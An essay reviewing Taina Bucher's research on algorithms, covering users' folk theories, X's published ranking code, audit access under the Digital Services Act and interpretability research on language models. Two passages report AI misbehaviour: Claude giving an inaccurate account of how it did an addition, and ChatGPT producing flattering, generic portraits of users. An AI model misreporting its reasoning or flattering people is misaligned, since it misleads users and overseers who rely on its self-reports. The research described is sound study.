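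Kayla's progress from odd suggestions to a puzzled tweet fits this account well, and the account adds an order of events that Bucher's collection of scenes lacks. It is harder to reconcile with the 25 participants in Illinois, nearly all of whom used Facebook every day, because the process had apparently never started for them. The account would also need to explain how a theory that grows out of experience can be wrong. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a later article by Eslami's group, reports ten different "folk theories" among 40 users, and they can hardly all be right.

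The algorithmic imaginary now has its own literature. Schellewald, Firth and Lin review it in *Algorithmic imaginaries* and offer an updated definition of the concept. They think it differs from rival concepts, such as mental models and folk theories, because it puts emotion at the centre. In a master's thesis, *Re-imagining the Algorithmic Imaginary Through Psychoanalysis, Cinema and Sludge*, Jones (2025) finds the concept useful but vague. It does cover a lot, including a feeling of unease, a theory about timing and a wish that Facebook would behave better.

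### Who decides what counts as the algorithm

The study of configurations looks at how people use the word "algorithm" and what they gain by it. Bucher mentions a London bookshop that once labelled its shelf of staff recommendations the "human algorithm". No computer was involved, but the word evidently served a purpose for the shop. Bucher takes the idea of configurations from Donna Haraway, whose best-known figure, the cyborg, combines contradictory notions. An algorithm can likewise be described as neutral in one setting and heartless in another. The researcher asks who describes it this way, on what occasion, and to whose advantage, as Bucher did with Trending Topics.

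For example, in late 2013 Facebook told users on its help pages that "the News Feed algorithm" used several factors to choose the top stories. In the summer of 2014 there was an outcry over an experiment in which Facebook had changed the number of positive and negative posts in the feeds of more than half a million people. During the outcry, Facebook removed the mention of the algorithm from its help pages and wrote instead that what users saw depended on their own connections and activity, and on how many comments and likes a post received. Bucher reads the new wording as an attempt to give users back some control, and some of the responsibility, if only rhetorically.

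Similarly, the man in charge of Spotify's Discover Weekly called it "humans all the way down", although software makes each listener's playlist by comparing their taste with other people's playlists.

Evidence like this is public and datable, and researchers can collect it without the company's permission. It shows how a company wants people to think about its system. It doesn't establish why Facebook changed the wording or whether the ranking changed too. To find out whether the ranking changed, a researcher would have to go back to counting posts.

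Chapter 6 of the book applies the tactic to journalism. Bucher interviews people in Scandinavian newsrooms about how they incorporate algorithms into their work and products, and what they think algorithms are. Newsrooms are a sensible choice after the Trending dispute, because anyone automating part of a newspaper has to decide which choices to leave to editors and which to software. The title of a 2017 article in the University of Oslo's list of Bucher's publications, *Machines don't have instincts*, contrasts software with the news sense that journalists claim to have.

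Interviews are a good way to learn how a newsroom divides work between editors and software, and what the staff want that division to mean. They are weaker evidence of what the software does. Journalists have an interest in believing that nobody can automate their judgment, just as Facebook had an interest in calling Trending objective. By Bucher's own standards, researchers should study the claim that "machines don't have instincts" rather than accept it as a finding about machines.

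A sceptic might object that this is no longer research on algorithms. Seaver observes, in Carrigan's summary, that social scientists who speak of algorithms are often studying a larger system, such as search or predictive policing, of which an algorithm is only one part. Bucher does this deliberately and uses the word "algorithm" in that broader sense. The drawback is that a finding about "the algorithm" may concern a ranking formula, a help page or an editor's idea of the job, and readers have to check which one each time.

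Christin offers a more practical programme for studying algorithms. She agrees that researchers should stop thinking of them as sealed technical objects, but she also criticises broad cultural critiques for often paying little attention to what people do with a system in a particular place. She proposes three strategies for ethnographers. "Refraction" means studying what changes when software, people and institutions meet, which is close to what Bucher looks for in newsrooms. "Comparison" means setting cases side by side to find out what is peculiar to each system. Bucher's feed study would have benefited from comparison, because a second account with different friends would have shown which results were due to Facebook and which to Bucher's own circle.

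In "triangulation", the ethnographer uses the algorithm itself to draw richer accounts from people. FeedVis came close to this in 2015, when Eslami and colleagues showed each participant the posts hidden from them and asked them to talk. Participants began to discuss a brother whose posts they had been missing, or a friend they would have comforted if they had known.

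## What follows for transparency, auditing and explainability

For someone wondering why a brother had gone quiet, the posts in FeedVis were more useful than Facebook's code would have been. Bucher wants anyone who calls for transparency to first ask what exactly a company should show and what people expect to learn from it.

### Transparency and the code behind X

Bucher distrusts the hope behind many calls for transparency that people can gain control of something by revealing how it works. Bucher calls this hope the "Enlightenment Vision", a phrase from the feminist scholar Susan H. Williams that Nicole Dewandre had used in a review of Pasquale's book.

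Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford examine the same hope at more length in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency. For example, disclosure does little when nobody has the power to act on it, and a system can change before anyone finishes studying it. They would rather hold a whole arrangement of people and machines to account than look inside one component, a position close to Bucher's. Paßmann and Boersma distinguish "formalized transparency", which adds to what people know about the contents of a black box, from "practical transparency", which is skill in dealing with a box that stays shut. Michael, the musician with the ten-minute theory, wanted the practical kind.

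X, formerly Twitter, has since provided a good test of Bucher's argument, though applying it to this case extends her book, which came out earlier. On March 31, 2023, the company published much of the code that chooses and orders posts in its For You feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could now work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

The 2023 system predicted how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it and so on, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a reply had a weight of 13.5, 27 times that of a like, so a like had a weight of 0.5. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. On these two signals it scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. A post with a 40% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.227 and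 ranks just below it. If the chance of a reply were 0.3%, the second post would score 0.2405 and rank first. After the release, anyone could do this calculation, but only with invented probabilities, because X did not release the trained model that produces the real ones.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, studied the version that X published in September 2025. It has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and worked backwards, asking where each component gets its inputs and whether the released system still uses it. They followed a reply by a paying subscriber on its way to someone who doesn't follow that person:

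| Step | What readers of the code can see | What X kept back |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removes posts more than 48 hours old | The rule and the number | Nothing |
| A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement | That the author's verified status is one of its inputs | The model |
| The system adds up the weighted predictions | The method | The weights, which are all 0.0 in the release |
| The system lowers the score, because the post is a reply and comes from a stranger | Two default multipliers of 0.75, or 0.5625 together | The values in use |
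| Filters remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent | The four filters | Whether they are on, and how Grok defines the labels |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in all where the code depends on something X hadn't released. As a result, a reader can tell which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards. The two also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the 2025 feed no longer uses. A less careful reader would have assumed X was withholding these settings too, or would have described a system X had stopped running. Musk had said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository received only two substantial updates after its first release. Bucher's work would lead one to expect all of this.

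Some of what they found is harder for Bucher to accommodate. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Outsiders might have suspected this from watching the feed, but the code showed the exact multipliers. The 2025 code also contains a Grok label for whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict it. But the system can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it has served to each user. Because the label doesn't change the feed, nobody could have discovered it by counting posts.

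In January 2026, X published a rewritten system. According to PPC Land, the documentation said that engineers had removed every hand-made feature and relied on a model based on Grok to judge relevance. X withheld the weights "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks, complained that the release included the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. The computer scientist John Thickstun called the release a pretence of transparency and said that X's own engineers were losing their understanding of how the system decides.

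On August 13, X published the weights after all. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, judged the release much more substantial than earlier ones and reported that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. The weight of a reply had fallen to 5.0. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that the release also covers the filters for problematic posts, and that people can run parts of the ranking system outside X. So X had chosen to withhold the weights in January, and it reversed that decision within seven months. This supports Bucher's suspicion that companies find ignorance useful, but it also suggests that demanding the weights was worthwhile.

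The same release included "Under the Hood", a tool that lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file on how the ranking has affected them. According to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026), the file consists mostly of aggregate statistics in a raw format. In September, X began to tell users when a local law had reduced a post's visibility, as Washenko (2026) reported in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*. This is a small addition, but it tells users why fewer people saw their post, which they can't learn from the weights.

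Outsiders also need to know that the published code is the code X runs. Musk promised in July to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check whether it is the code in use, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Auditors outside and inside

Bucher calls audits for discrimination admirable and recommends investigations by the journalists Julia Angwin and Nicholas Diakopoulos as instructive examples of reverse engineering. She also mentions a lawsuit in which the law itself was the obstacle.

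Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who had both worked on FeedVis, brought the suit against the US government in 2016 with two other researchers and a news publisher. The researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms of service forbade. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a site's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law. The researchers' plans were therefore not criminal, and he dismissed the case as moot. The ruling more or less gave them what they wanted, but it doesn't bind other courts or stop a company from shutting researchers out. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of a New York University team that was studying political advertisements.

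Stephen Casper and colleagues raise a different objection in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that outside tests are too weak even when they are legal. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, training data, details of how the company uses the system and the results of the company's own tests.

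The number of possible inputs explains much of the worry about black-box audits. A chatbot that reads text as tokens, or word fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Ashby's box had only two inputs, and one cell of its table still stayed empty. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of searching blindly. The auditor can also retrain the model a little to find out whether a dangerous ability is missing or merely suppressed.

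The call for documents and context supports Bucher. In the Trending affair, the guidelines for editors explained more than the software would have. The call for access to internals does not support her, partly because the two sides want to know different things. Bucher wants to know a system's general principles, which an outsider can often find. A few outputs may also be enough to show that a system discriminates. But an auditor may have to judge whether a chatbot will ever reveal someone's medical records, and many harmless answers are poor evidence that it won't. Inspecting the internals doesn't prove that either, but it gives the auditor a better chance of finding the failure, so for this purpose it is not a distraction.

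Few auditors have been able to inspect an algorithm's source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one did so. The European Union's Digital Services Act may change this. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need it to study systemic risks such as threats to elections or public health. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

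In November 2026 it was still unclear whether researchers could use Article 40 to obtain ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the provision on vetted researchers neither mentions nor excludes source code, and that regulators can already make platforms explain the design and logic of their recommendations.

Researchers who apply have to know what to ask for, and reading published code helps them work that out. Bekavac and Mayer propose a specific request for each gap in X's release. To find out how much the blue checkmark affects a post's score, for instance, they suggest asking how the ranking model scores matched posts with the author's verified status switched on and off. Neither the code nor an outside test would give the answer alone. The request amounts to Ashby's experiment, run on the real model with the company's cooperation.

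### Explaining a trained model

Bucher suspects that "nobody can explain it" may be an alibi, since engineers know the general principles of machine learning well. She is writing about news feeds, search engines and card companies. The chapter doesn't cover large language models, which power chatbots and learn to predict the next token of a text.

Engineers know the principles of these models too, since they choose the network's design, the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights. But nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question, and the team that trained a single network may be unable to explain it. Bucher's comparison with the University of Copenhagen, which no one person fully understands either, fails here because someone at the university can explain each part of it. No one at an AI company can say what most of the individual weights are for. Dario Amodei,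 the head of Anthropic, admitted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not understand how their own systems work, but he was arguing for more research, not offering an alibi.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. The researchers built a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret, traced how those parts influenced one another, and checked their findings by altering the corresponding activity in the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated a representation of Texas and then reached Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered Sacramento.

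To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to get the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one. An outsider who relied on that answer would have been wrong about the mechanism. The researchers' method of tracing the model's computation gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. So they could explain some of the model's behavior, but nobody could explain it fully. A company can still misuse the lack of a full explanation as an excuse, even though a bank that can't explain its lending model has chosen to use it.

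The philosopher Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, thinks that complete explanations will always be out of reach and that people will have to make do with partial interpretations. One reason is that an explanation has to leave things out for anyone to follow it. Demichelis illustrates this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which an empire makes a map as large as its territory and later generations find it useless. But a partial interpretation can be enough to show what is wrong with a network, without an account of every number in it. In one of Demichelis's examples, a program that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow, because the wolves in its training photographs were standing in it.

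Longo's work on how algorithms take shape for users extends Bucher's second tactic, and Longo has also applied the critique of the black box to language models. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), Longo and Kudina discuss people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. The blogger Adam Chandler received a flattering and fairly generic portrait, and concluded that it reflected the tone of his chats more than his life. People also posted their portraits on Reddit, where one user joked that they all said the same thing.

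Longo and Kudina argue that such people are already judging the system in public, without waiting for anyone to open it. They consider it a category mistake to look for an algorithm's political meaning in its code, like touring the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking to see the university. The Reddit users do help Bucher's case, since they learned by comparing outputs that the model's apparent insight into each of them was partly flattery. But X's multiplier for paying authors was a line of code with an obvious political meaning. Longo and Kudina could answer that it acquired this meaning only when people read it and argued about it, though people still had to see the code to do that. The chapter's practical advice is more moderate than its theory, recommending that policymakers study how people live with AI systems "alongside audits of models and data".

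Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, looks for an alternative to transparency in the theory of knowledge. Durán's view, called computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are usually true. Evidence of reliability comes from technical performance, fit with established science, and scrutiny by the wider community, which are similar to the grounds on which people trust microscopes.

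Durán's main example is a program from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, so it would rank a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When its makers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that it is circular to justify believing a result by pointing to the functions that produced it. The program is unreliable because no science connects the shape of a face with crime, which is partly a matter of law and social circumstances.

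That seems right about the verdict but too dismissive of transparency. One feature the program used was the curvature of the mouth. Because the critics Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West knew which features mattered, they could suggest that the program had simply learned who was smiling. So even if knowing how a program works may not give people a reason to believe it, it can help them see when they shouldn't.

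Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán notes that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. An outsider would need the bank's test results and records of how its staff built and maintained a lending model to judge whether it is reliable for a particular group of borrowers, and the bank keeps most of this information to itself. An applicant who learns that the model is usually right still doesn't know why it rejected her application.
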